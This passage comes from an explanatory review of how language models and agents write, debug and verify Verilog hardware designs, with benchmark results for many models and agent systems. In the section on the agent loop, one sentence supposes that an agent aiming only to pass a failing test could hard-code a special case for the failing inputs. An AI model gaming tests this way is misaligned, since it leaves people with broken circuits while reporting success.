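At least two of the six remaining failures are on easy problems, although Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute all six to complex timing or unusual specifications. One problem is to create eight flip-flops, one-bit memories that copy their input on each tick of the clock. The usual answer is a single line, `always @(posedge clk) q <= d;`, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 can certainly write. Another is to fix a simple bug in a circuit that selects between two inputs. When every model fails such an easy exercise, the most likely explanation is a fault in the test. If all six problems are faulty, a perfect model would score 96.2%, only about five points above Claude Opus 4.6.

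The other errors cluster in circuits with memory, whose output depends on what happened on earlier clock ticks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on arithmetic but 71.7% on sequential logic, the category that includes the flip-flops. The models differed most on state machines, which move between a fixed set of states according to their inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, ScaleRTL 59.7% and CodeV-R1 48.1%.

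Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that specialist training mainly teaches a model to write code that compiles and adds no new understanding of hardware. Their own results are more favorable to specialist training. ScaleRTL started as a general reasoning model that scored 49.0%. Specialist training cut its compile errors by 32.7 points and raised its correct answers by 26.0 points, so most of the code that now compiled also worked. The original model also typically failed all ten attempts at 16 problems, and after the training this was no longer true of nine of them.

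### Does the code make good hardware?

A circuit can pass its tests and still be a poor design. It may take up twice the area it needs, or its Verilog may work in simulation even though a synthesis tool can't turn it into gates. Fu and colleagues checked for both flaws in February and March 2026. They gave 32 models five attempts at each of 202 problems, 155 from VerilogEval and 47 from RTLLM.

Each answer had to get through a syntax check, synthesis into gates from an open 45-nanometre library, and a simulation. The team then compared the circuits that passed with an expert's version:

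cost = 0.5 × (area ÷ expert's area) + 0.5 × (delay ÷ expert's delay) + 0.1 × (extra warnings)

quality score = 100 ÷ cost, up to a maximum of 100

Suppose a circuit is 20% larger than the expert's but just as fast, and the synthesis tool gives one extra warning. Its total is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, so it scores 83. A circuit that fails any of the checks scores 0. The most complex problems count up to 24 times as much as the simplest.

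The table shows some of the results. "Solved" is the weighted share of problems that a model got right at least once in five attempts. The quality scores leave out 26 problems that had no usable expert design, which is why one quality score is higher than the share solved.

| Model | Solved | Quality, best of five | Quality, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 85.1 | 78.5 |
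| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.5% | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 83.8% | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (open) | 60.3% | 63.0 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 59.4% | 58.8 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo (open) | 22.3% | 18.1 | 9.4 |

Fourteen models scored at least 66, another 15 scored between 43 and 66, and three scored below 43. No open model reached the top group. The rankings hardly changed when the team altered the weights or synthesised the circuits again with two older manufacturing libraries.

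None of the 32 models was a Verilog specialist, so the study measures how good general models are but doesn't compare them with specialists. Gemini 3 Pro came first, despite scoring 64.4% in NVIDIA's test. This supports the idea that its syntax errors in NVIDIA's test came largely from the set-up.

On average, the share of problems a model solved within five attempts was 7.5 points higher than its quality score. This modest gap means that when the better models get a circuit right, the hardware is usually close to an expert's. Consistency was a bigger problem, as quality fell by 3.7 to 22.1 points when the team counted a typical attempt instead of the best of five. Fu and colleagues argue that this makes models unready for automated design, where a mistake in one step carries over into the next. Their objection is weaker when an agent can test several attempts and keep the best.

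Only 195 of the 32,320 attempts passed the syntax check and then failed in synthesis. Models from closed labs tended to fail late, with structural errors or circuits so large that synthesis ran out of time. The open models more often left out a required module or put simulation-only commands in the design. Fu and colleagues suspect that open models learned from Verilog written for simulation rather than manufacture. But Mistral-Nemo alone produced 57 of the 195 failures, so this one weak model may account for much of the pattern among open models.

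Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison that includes specialists, *TuRTLe*. They tested forty open models on VerilogEval, RTLLM and two smaller tasks, and left out closed models because they couldn't guarantee identical conditions for them. On average, 76.4% of the circuits the models wrote from a specification had correct syntax, but only 42.4% worked. Nearly all of the working circuits could also be synthesized, and they came close to the human designs in power, speed and area. The team notes that these were probably the easiest circuits.

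Large general models with reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1, did best in TuRTLe. But specialist models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, such as OriGen and HaVen-CodeQwen, were competitive with much larger models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think that making a general model even larger and training a small one heavily on RTL are both good ways to get a strong RTL model.

### The best results for specialists

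CodeV-R1 takes the second approach. Zhu and colleagues collected Verilog from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3 describe each piece in words. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote code from the descriptions, along with its reasoning. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 87,000 of the harder examples.

Reinforcement learning came next, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely. CodeV-R1 used 3,100 problems and gave a reward only if the model's circuit matched the reference in simulation. The whole process took 2,656 processor-hours, or about a week on 16 NVIDIA A100s.

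On RTLLM, CodeV-R1 solved 72.9% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41.7% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounted for 15.5 points of CodeV-R1's score. The result is impressive for its size, since DeepSeek-R1 has almost a hundred times as many parameters, although it uses only a fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 still did better on VerilogEval, scoring 81.5% to CodeV-R1's 69.9%. Limiting answers to 4,096 tokens cut CodeV-R1's RTLLM score to 7.1% and DeepSeek-R1's to 29.0%.

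The specialist also depended on general models, which wrote the descriptions, reasoning and code it learned from. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor GPT-4o is current, so CodeV-R1's win doesn't show how it would do against current models.

Other reported successes also rely on comparisons with older general models. *VeriReason* (2025) reports that its model scored 83.1% on VerilogEval-Machine when given five attempts, more than GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old at the time. In *OpenRTLSet* (2026), fine-tuning on Verilog clearly improved three small open models, but the main general model in the comparison was GPT-4o.

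InCoder-32B has the strongest recent result. In *InCoder-32B*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the model on RealBench, which uses real open-source designs, including an encryption circuit and a small processor. It wrote 62.7% of the individual modules correctly at the first attempt, compared with 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23.1% for the best of the other open models.

There are several reasons to be cautious about InCoder-32B's lead on RealBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it on the paper's three other chip-design tests, including one for repairing faulty Verilog. Sonnet was also the only closed model in the comparison, and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 14.6 points higher than Sonnet in NVIDIA's study. RealBench's designs are public, and InCoder-32B was trained partly on public code, so its training data may have included some of the answers. Claude's may have too, but a lead on only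 one of four tests needs some explanation.

The best new evidence for specialist training comes from InCoder-32B, which is a broad coding model rather than a chip-only one. Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch on general code and then on five engineering fields, including chip design and 3D modelling. It solved 74.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in ordinary software, more than any other open model they tried.

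Cost was a large part of the case for ChipNeMo, but it now matters less. Fu and colleagues paid about $0.002 per problem for Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked third of the 32 models. GPT-5 Pro cost $0.26 per problem and did slightly worse. Saving a fraction of a cent per circuit is a weak reason to train a small model, though a company may still want one that runs on its own computers so that its designs stay private.

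### Why did general models catch up?

Size is part of the explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 31.9% with 7 billion parameters and 47.6% with 32 billion. But newer and larger models aren't always better. Fu and colleagues gave the original GPT-5 a quality score of 50.5, well below the older GPT-4o's 68.0, though later versions of GPT-5 scored higher than both. They conclude that the training after pretraining matters a great deal.

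The clearest evidence is for the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same 671-billion-parameter base but trained R1 much more heavily in reasoning. R1 scored 12.8 points higher than V3 on VerilogEval and 3.9 points higher on RTLLM.

Reasoning doesn't always help, though. Half of the 14 top models in Fu and colleagues' study were not reasoning models. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) reports that a reasoning version of InCoder-32B scored 63.1% on RealBench's modules, up from 62.7% for the original, but fell from 80.7 to 75.4 on another Verilog test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but without special Verilog training, scored 1.6% on VerilogEval. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 51.3%, so reasoning seems to help only when a model has already learned enough.

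Skills may also transfer from other kinds of programming. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this with K2-Think, an open reasoning model whose training, they say, included no RTL. It scored 67.1% on VerilogEval, slightly above the 66.3% scored by an early version of CodeV-R1 trained on 87,000 Verilog examples. After reinforcement learning on RTL problems, K2-Think rose to 73.1%. Some Verilog may have got into such a large collection of text, but the result is still good evidence for transfer. Most models also did best on arithmetic and simple wiring, which have more in common with ordinary programming than state machines do.

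Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may simply have trained their leading closed models on a lot of Verilog. Outsiders can't check this, and Fu and colleagues say the way these models fail is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. If the companies did this, general models caught up partly by training on the same material as the specialist models.

Size and specialist training can partly replace each other. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) analysed 306 faulty designs and found that greater size and specialist training each reduced the errors caused by poor knowledge of RTL. Nobody has published a test of a leading general model before and after heavy RTL training. Specialist training improved nearly every smaller model researchers tried it on, so it might well improve the largest ones too.

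### How far the tests are from real chips

VerilogEval is now almost too easy to distinguish the best models. Yu and colleagues note that MAGE, a system of several cooperating agents, exceeds 95% on it. Its problems and many solutions are also public, so models may have memorised some answers. Zhu and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled the test problems, but outsiders can't tell whether the closed labs did the same. The tests also contain mistakes. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues corrected the reference solutions to six VerilogEval problems and four RTLLM problems, and dropped two other RTLLM problems.

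Scores are much lower on newer tests. When CVDP came out in June 2025, no model got more than 34% of its code-writing tasks right at the first attempt. The best published score on the 302 single-attempt design tasks was still 33.56% in April 2026, according to *ChipCraftBrain*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, achieved that score, so it is probably a poor measure of what current models can do.

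Yu and colleagues tested newer models on ChipBench in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the best single-attempt score, at 30.7%. GPT-4o, which gets about 65% on VerilogEval and RTLLM, scored 10.4%. No model wrote more than two of the nine processor parts correctly, and GPT-3.5 got one right. When the team asked for a complete design with all its smaller modules, every model failed.

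Each overall score is the average of the scores for the three categories, so the six modules that build on others count for a third of the total, and one of them can change a model's score by more than five points. Yu and colleagues tested no RTL-specific models, so it is unclear whether specialists would handle realistic modules better. The main reason to think they might is InCoder-32B's result on RealBench.

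Even ChipBench is far from industrial work. Its modules average 62 lines, while Yu and colleagues say that industrial ones typically exceed 10,000. Much of the difficulty at that scale is making many modules work together, which a test of single modules barely measures.

Models did better at repairing circuits than at writing them. The debugging tasks used working modules with added errors, such as a wrong operator, a wrong constant or a signal that changes one clock tick late. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 47.5% on the first attempt. Some of the other results seem to reflect problems with the set-up, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed only 2.7% while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 34.8%.

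Engineers usually find such bugs by looking at waveforms, recordings of how each signal changes over time. Yu and colleagues also gave the models these recordings, but this lowered scores more often than it raised them.

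## How does an agent use design tools to correct its own circuits?

An agent writes a circuit, runs it in a simulator, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or its budget runs out. This loop has raised scores on CVDP's design problems from roughly half to over 90%. ACE-RTL, an NVIDIA system from early 2026, used a specialist model to write the code and a general model to debug it. Newer general models have done at least as well without the specialist. But the loop only fixes errors that some tool reports, and some circuits that pass all their tests are still wrong.

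### The loop, step by step

In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) built a simple agent that works with any language model. A program sends the model a task and a list of commands it can use. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it and sends back the output. This continues until the model gives the command `task_complete`. In the improved version, the model must read every file, write a plan, edit the code and check it with the tools, in that order, before it can finish.

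In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write a circuit that converts binary numbers to Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by only one bit. It read the specification and the testbench, wrote a one-line circuit and compiled it. It then ran a linter, which looks for suspicious code, followed by a synthesis tool and the simulator. The linter gave warnings about the testbench, which Gemini hadn't written, so Gemini ran the linter again on its own file and got no warnings.

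That circuit worked the first time. For a case where the first draft is wrong, suppose an agent has to write the 8-bit saturating adder described earlier, and its draft contains this line:

```verilog
assign y = (a + b > 8'd255) ? 8'd255 : a + b;
```

The compiler accepts it, because the syntax is fine. The agent then runs a testbench that works out the right answers with ordinary integers, and the simulator prints:

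```text
a=10   b=20   expected=30   got=30   ok
a=200  b=100  expected=255  got=44   MISMATCH
```

The model now needs an explanation for the 44. The cause is the width rule described earlier: Verilog does the addition in eight bits, so the sum loses its carry and the comparison is never true. The fix is to store the sum in nine bits and check the top one:

```verilog
wire [8:0] sum;
assign sum = a + b;
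assign y   = sum[8] ? 8'd255 : sum[7:0];
```

The agent runs the simulator again, gets 255 and stops.

This worked only because the testbench was good. The first draft would have passed if the testbench had tested only small numbers, or if it had calculated the expected answer with the same faulty Verilog expression, because both results would have wrapped to 44. An agent aiming only to pass the failing test could have added a special case for 200 and 100.

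Agents also need a limit on time, money or attempts, because some never find a solution. The limit matters more when the tools are slow. In *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents designed circuits that run small language models. A full round of checks on one of these designs takes 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours can finish only four rounds. In the main test of correctness, about 26% of attempts ran out of time, commands or tokens before the agent submitted anything.

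### Why an error message may not be enough

A wrong output from an adder points almost directly to the cause, but in a circuit with memory, the mistake may have happened many clock ticks before the output goes wrong. *SeqFeed* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that see only a mismatch and start guessing. An agent blames the reset, changes the code, gets another mismatch and then blames something else.

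Du and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds up a stream of numbers. It receives 5 and 10 but outputs 20 instead of 15. Their system lets the agent query particular signals at particular moments, as it would a database. The agent asks for the running total when the last number arrives and finds 10, although it should be 5, so the circuit has counted the 5 twice. The agent traces the total back through the code and finds that the circuit adds a number whenever one is available instead of waiting until it has accepted the number. With these tools, all six model set-ups that the team tried solved more of the 256 test problems, by at least 8.7 percentage points.

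AIChipBench reports a larger experiment on the same question, in which agents made 384 attempts with each of three kinds of feedback. When the agents saw only wrong outputs, 144 designs passed the final tests. This rose to 208 when the feedback also showed that some stored value was wrong, and to 295 when it identified the first wrong value. The agents spent about the same total time in each case, so identifying the first wrong value halved the time per successful design. Most of these agents' early failures therefore did not reflect a hard limit on what the models could do.

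### Early agents: VerilogCoder and MAGE

Researchers had built loops like this by 2024. *VerilogCoder* (2024) describes an NVIDIA system that splits a problem into smaller tasks for several agents, which share a syntax checker, a simulator and a tool for tracing signals through waveforms. The system scored 94.2% on a later version of VerilogEval-Human.

*MAGE* (2024) divides the work among four agents. One writes a testbench, another writes the circuit, a third judges the results and a fourth debugs. It also generates 20 candidate circuits and works on the most promising ones. According to *ChipCraftBrain*, MAGE's underlying model solved 72.4% of VerilogEval problems in a single attempt, 83.9% as a single agent and 93.6% in the full system. The loop therefore added 11.5 points, and the extra agents and candidates added about 10 more.

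Ready-made coding agents can now run the loop without a special system around them. In a small trial in *FinHardBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each got a free simulator and three financial circuits to build. Both solved all three, in under three minutes each. Single attempts by other models had succeeded 78%, 11% and 6% of the time on the same circuits. But the agents also ran on newer, stronger models, so the loop doesn't explain all of the improvement.

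### How ACE-RTL combines a specialist with a general model

MAGE did much worse on CVDP, which has harder problems than VerilogEval. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argued in *ACE-RTL* that agents built on general models lacked hardware knowledge, while specialist models were bad at planning and at reading long error reports. They combined both kinds of model in a three-part system.

The Generator, the only specialist part, writes and edits the circuit. Deng and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, on 1.7 million RTL examples. They started with about 157,000 good designs from public sources. General models wrote specifications for these designs, removed features from them or added bugs, and the Generator learned to write a design from its specification, restore a missing feature or fix a bug. Training took about 10,000 processor-hours.

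The Reflector is a general model, Claude 4 Sonnet. After each failed simulation, it reads the specification, the code and the errors, and writes a diagnosis with advice for the Generator.

The Coordinator, a set of scripts that also uses Claude 4 Sonnet, records which fixes the system has tried and their results. If the same error persists for several rounds, it discards the circuit and has the Generator start again with the lessons from the failed attempts. This worked for a circuit that detects jitter, which is irregular timing in a clock signal. Every draft had started checking for jitter before measuring a first interval for comparison. After two restarts, the Generator added a flag that made the circuit wait for that measurement.

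ACE-RTL runs five of these loops at once, with up to 30 rounds each, and stops when any of them produces a circuit that passes. Running five in parallel cut the average number of rounds from 11.3 to 4.1. It used only 12% more tokens, because shorter loops build up shorter histories.

The table shows the share of CVDP problems that each system solved in at least one trial. "Specialist" means the Generator.

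| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet alone | Specialist alone | MAGE with Claude 4 Sonnet | MAGE with the specialist | ACE-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete partial code (94 problems) | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Write from a specification (78) | 51.3% | 52.6% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 96.2% |
| Modify existing code (55) | 49.1% | 67.3% | 50.9% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Fix bugs (35) | 54.3% | 57.1% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 91.4% |

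The specialist was much better than Claude at modifying code, which Deng and colleagues had trained it to do. On the other three tasks, it led by only one to three points. Removing the loop's Reflector and Coordinator made a much bigger difference, lowering the average score across the four tasks from 89.8% to 54.4%.

Deng and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. Advice from the Reflector clearly helped, the Coordinator's record of earlier attempts helped most, and restarts gave a further clear improvement. When they replaced the specialist with Claude 4 Sonnet and kept everything else, the system still did well, but not as well as the full version. They didn't test a loop in which the specialist also does the debugging, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from Claude's reasoning and how much from simply having feedback.

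ACE-RTL also had a big advantage over the models working alone, because its simulator ran the same tests that decided its score. It could make up to 150 attempts at a problem and see the errors each time.

### Was the specialist still needed?

In 2026, NVIDIA tested ACE-RTL with a single general model doing all three jobs. It used its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and is free to download, and compared it with two other open models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, in the same loop. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents the model as one for agents in general and includes results on ordinary software tasks.

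| Model in the ACE-RTL loop | Average over nine CVDP categories | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 97.1% | 6,629 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.2% | 22,579 |
| GLM 5.2 | 92.1% | 9,156 |

The nine categories include the four that Deng and colleagues had used, along with reusing modules, improving code and writing three kinds of tests. NVIDIA also scored each model alone and in the loop. With the loop, Nemotron rose from 65.7% to 100%, Kimi from 68.6% to 97.1% and GLM from 44.0% to 94.3%. Those percentages fit a set of 35 problems, so they probably cover only the bug-fixing category. If so, Nemotron solved two more problems than GLM in the loop.

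NVIDIA was reporting on its own model, in an agent its own researchers designed, and gave no cost per solved problem. Nemotron used 71% fewer tokens per round than Kimi, but the total cost also depends on how many rounds each model needed and the price of its tokens.

All three models beat the original ACE-RTL's 89.8%, although the original used an older Claude model and its average covered fewer categories. A high score therefore did not require a separate specialist model. But Nemotron had some specialist training, because NVIDIA had included RTL exercises in its training data that were made with the same method as the Generator's.

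That training may well have helped. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, Nemotron ranked below GLM-5.2 in independent tests of general ability, yet it beat GLM at circuit design. Alternatively, the loop might suit Nemotron better. NVIDIA could have settled this by testing a version of Nemotron trained without the RTL exercises.

### Does tool feedback make domain training unnecessary?

The best evidence that agents use design tools to correct their own circuits comes from agents that use only general models. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 the same nine CVDP categories and let it keep trying. It solved 23.9% of the problems in the first round and eventually solved all of them, though the code-completion category took 82 rounds. The CVDP runs used about 204 million tokens.

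*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026), from the Belgian research centre imec, runs Kimi K3, an open general model, in a loop of edits and tests with a fixed budget. A fixed program keeps only the changes that get further through the tests, which prevents the agent from building on an edit that made things worse. On CVDP's 302 single-attempt design problems, Kimi K3 solved 182 with its first draft and 286 with the loop, at about $1 per solved problem. ChipCraftBrain, which uses Claude models, also solved 286 with up to five rounds of corrections.

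In the four categories that Deng and colleagues tested, ChipArc solved 247 of 262 problems and ACE-RTL solved 233. Kimi K3 is newer than either model in ACE-RTL, so this isn't a fair comparison of specialist and general systems. But the results show that a company starting today could skip training a Generator and get better results than ACE-RTL did.

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues also put Kimi K3 into the older systems and ran all three on 92 CVDP problems designed for agents. On average, ChipArc solved 88.7, ACE-RTL 83.3 and MAGE 80.7. The original ACE-RTL might have done better, because they had to replace its specialist, which NVIDIA hasn't released, and ran one loop at a time instead of five. Still, the three systems were fairly close once they shared a strong general model, even though MAGE had been far behind ACE-RTL in NVIDIA's tests.

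However, the specialist did better in the only experiment that swapped it for a general model in the same loop. The general model was Claude 4 Sonnet, which is now old, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a current model.

A model must also be able to interpret feedback to benefit from it. In Yubeaton and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.7 ran the simulator in 97% of its attempts and solved 28% of the problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it in 18% and solved 42%. Access to tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 36.7% to 43.5% but lowered Gemini's from 47.4% to 42.4%. One of Gemini's runs crashed because the simulator printed more text than the model could take in. The stricter five-step instructions brought Gemini's score back to 47.6%.

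These scores are far below those of ChipArc and GPT-5.3, probably not only because the models differ. Yubeaton and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when a circuit was finished, while the agents that scored above 90% kept getting results from the tests that would grade them. An engineer with a new design and no finished testbench would have much less help than that.

So the claim is too strong. Tool feedback has removed the need for a separate specialist model, at least on these benchmarks, but a model still has to learn RTL. General models do this during their own training, and extra RTL training may still make them better or cheaper.

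### Errors that no tool reports

The loop is good at fixing missing connections, wrong widths, code that doesn't compile, and timing faults that a test happens to trigger, but it can't fix a mistake that produces no error. Yu, Deng and colleagues warn that a pass may only mean that a circuit "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces", where the harness is the set of tests the agent could see.

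Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues checked how often this happens in 448 CVDP designs that had passed the official tests. They compared some of them with reference designs and reran tests with different random inputs, and found that at least 31 were wrong. One network circuit marked every valid packet as an error, and a stopwatch that had passed the official run by luck failed with 21 of 40 sets of random inputs. The true number is probably higher, because only 216 of the designs had anything to compare them with.

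The tests were part of the problem. When the team deliberately added small faults to the designs, CVDP's tests caught only 74% of those that changed the circuit's behaviour. Six sets of tests could never fail, including one that compared its model of the correct answer with itself, much like the adder testbench that repeats the adder's mistake.

AIChipBench tried to avoid this by grading designs on hidden tests, and 148 designs that had passed all the public tests failed the final grading. The hidden tests still missed faults. When Wang, Li and colleagues put 69 accepted designs through new tests of the same length, 45 failed at least once. Most of those designs were nearly right, since 96% of the individual test runs were correct, but a chip with a rare fault may still need a respin.

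Unclear specifications cause another kind of error. ACE-RTL got stuck on a decoder until the Reflector worked out, partly from the failed tests, that the data needed an extra alignment step, which the specification hadn't clearly described. If the tests had also left out that step, the agent would have had no reason to add it.

Better tools can reveal some hidden errors, which the agent can then fix. In another experiment, ChipArc designed an encryption circuit that passed its official tests and 24 more. A formal proof tool then found that the circuit ignored a new start signal if it arrived just after the previous job had finished. The tests had missed this error because they always left a gap between jobs. The tool produced a twelve-step example of the failure, and the agent fixed the error by changing eight lines.

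## How well do language models verify designs and write tool scripts?

General models can now build testbenches that compile, run and catch most bugs, but they rarely meet every requirement of a full verification job. In a November 2026 test, the best agent did so on only 20 of 95 designs. Small specialist models are still competitive at writing single assertions and at reaching untested parts of a circuit, although those comparisons leave out the newest general models.

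Verification takes so much effort partly because most circuits, like the 64-bit adder mentioned earlier, have too many possible cases to test. Engineers also have to work out the correct behaviour from a specification that may be vague, and trace every failure to its cause. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* cites a 2024 industry study in which chip projects averaged peaks of over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. The designers also spent about half their time on verification. If the two peaks coincide, verification takes up roughly three quarters of the engineers' time.

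### Building a complete testbench

In an industrial testbench, one part generates inputs, another records the outputs, and a reference model predicts what the outputs should be. A checker then compares the predicted and recorded outputs. Many companies build these testbenches in a standard framework called UVM (Universal Verification Methodology).

Language models were bad at verifying designs in 2025. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* split verification into separate tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, solved 25% of the problems on generating test inputs, 19% of those on assertions and 6% of those on checkers. The models often failed to write valid testbench code, even though it uses the same language as the circuits. GPT-5.3 later solved every problem in these categories, but it could see the result of each attempt and try again.

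*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. An agent gets a specification and a list of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and has to write a list of features to check, a test plan and a full UVM testbench. The 95 designs range from 142 to 22,722 lines of code. The agent can run its testbench on the correct design but can't see the design's code.

To succeed, a testbench must compile, accept the correct design and reject ten versions with deliberate faults. It must also cover at least 90% of the design on each of four measures, and its reference model must predict every output correctly for inputs the agent didn't choose. The table shows the best result for each model except GLM 5.3, which did slightly better in another agent program.

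| Agent program and model | Compiles | Accepts correct design | Catches all ten faults | Exact reference model | Enough coverage | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94.7% | 55.8% | 70.5% | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94.7% | 52.6% | 70.5% | 35.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.9% | 93.7% | 43.2% | 71.6% | 35.8% | 16.8% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 96.8% | 46.3% | 58.9% | 29.5% | 14.7% |
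| Claude Code, GLM 5.3 | 71.6% | 41.1% | 8.4% | 42.1% | 14.7% | 4.2% |

All five are general models, so the test doesn't show whether a specialist would do better. The top two are only one design apart.

The final column understates the agents' ability. GPT-6 Astra caught 85.8% of the individual faults, but an agent failed if it missed even one of the ten. Most of its failures involved coverage, and the agents worked without coverage reports. Engineers normally have these reports and can see the code they are trying to exercise. However, the test was easier than real work in one respect, because the agents could compare their predictions with a design known to be correct. On a real project, engineers have only the design they are checking, which may contain bugs.

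Qian and colleagues also examined 50 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra from an earlier round. In 70% of them, the main problem was weak tests. One circuit was supposed to accept network packets with the type code 0x0800. The agent tried several wrong codes, but none that differed from 0x0800 only in the last bit, so it missed a fault in how the circuit checked that bit. In another attempt, one phase of the test lasted more than 94 million clock cycles, and the simulation ran out of time.

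### Reaching untested cases

Coverage measures how much of a circuit the tests have exercised. A simulator can record which lines of code ran, which branches the code took and which signals changed between 0 and 1. These records show which parts of the design no test has reached, but someone still has to find inputs that reach them.

*CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a testbench that a model wrote for a Sobel filter, a circuit that finds edges in an image from a window of nine consecutive pixels. The testbench switched the `valid_in` signal on for each pixel and then off. Each time the signal went off, the circuit reset its pixel counter. The testbench compiled and ran, but the window never filled, so the edge-finding logic did nothing. The fix is to leave `valid_in` on while the pixels change.

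Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve such problems, starting from a model built for the same job in *LLM4Cov* (2026). During training, the model wrote several testbenches for a circuit, then used the simulator's report to try to repair the worst one. The reward was zero if a testbench failed to run, and otherwise increased with coverage. The team trained three versions, which were good at different circuits, and combined their skills in one model.

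The table shows how often each model reached the coverage target for a design. The larger designs come from CVDP, and verification engineers set the targets for them. The small modules come from VerilogEval and require 100% coverage.

| Model | Kind | Larger designs, first draft | Larger designs, up to three revisions | Small modules, up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORUS, 4 billion | Coverage specialist | 78.8% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
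| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | General | 32.5% | 74.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | Coding | 23.4% | 59.3% | 74.5% |
| CodeV-R1, 7 billion | RTL specialist | 14.5% | 29.9% | 68.5% |

The specialist had an impressive 46-point lead on the first drafts of the larger designs, but feedback cut it to under 14 points. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and the team tested no GPT or Claude model, so a current general model with more revisions might well catch up.

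A testbench can also reach high coverage and still miss a wrong output. GPT-6 Astra's testbenches reached the coverage target on 35 of the DVBench designs but caught all ten faults on only 25 of those.

### Writing assertions

Models are much better at translating a stated property into an assertion than at deciding which properties to check.

*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested both skills. In the main translation task, a model gets a testbench and a sentence written by a human expert, and has to write the matching assertion. A proof tool then checks whether the model's assertion is logically equivalent to the expert's. Comparing the text would be unreliable, because equivalent assertions can be written differently and changing one symbol can change an assertion's meaning. Of the two other tasks, one uses machine-generated properties, and in the other the model suggests an assertion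 from the RTL alone.

GPT-4o got 45.6% of the 79 human-written properties right in 2024. One of them said that after a write to a queue, data must eventually come out:

```systemverilog
wr_push |-> strong(##[0:$] rd_pop)   // expert
wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop           // GPT-4o
```

The expert's version allows the data to come out on the same clock tick or any later one. GPT-4o's version allows it only from the next tick and also leaves out `strong`, which is the worse mistake. Without `strong`, the assertion can never fail in a simulator or proof tool, because the data could always still come out later.

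Newer models do better. The scores below are for single attempts and come from *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* by Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), who built the first model in the table.

| Model | Kind | Human-written properties (79) | Machine-generated properties (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' model, 7 billion | Assertion specialist | 78.8% | 87.0% |
| CodeV-SVA, 14 billion | Assertion specialist | 75.8% | 84.0% |
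| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | General | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | General | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | General | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Coding | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| CodeV-R1, 7 billion | RTL specialist | 25.2% | 37.4% |

The specialists score slightly higher, but the test has only 79 human-written properties, so the differences among the top four could easily be chance. With five attempts, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both reached about 90%, close to the top specialist's 92.4%. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

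CodeV-R1's scores show that a company relying on small specialist models might need a different one for each job. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-Coder to write Verilog, which greatly improved its circuit code but made no difference on the human-written assertions. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Verification, Testing, and Design*, a survey by Jha, Hassan and colleagues, reports the same problem in an earlier model that had extra training on chip-design text in general. That model beat others of its size at assertions but lost to GPT-4, and its developers concluded that it needed training on formal verification in particular.

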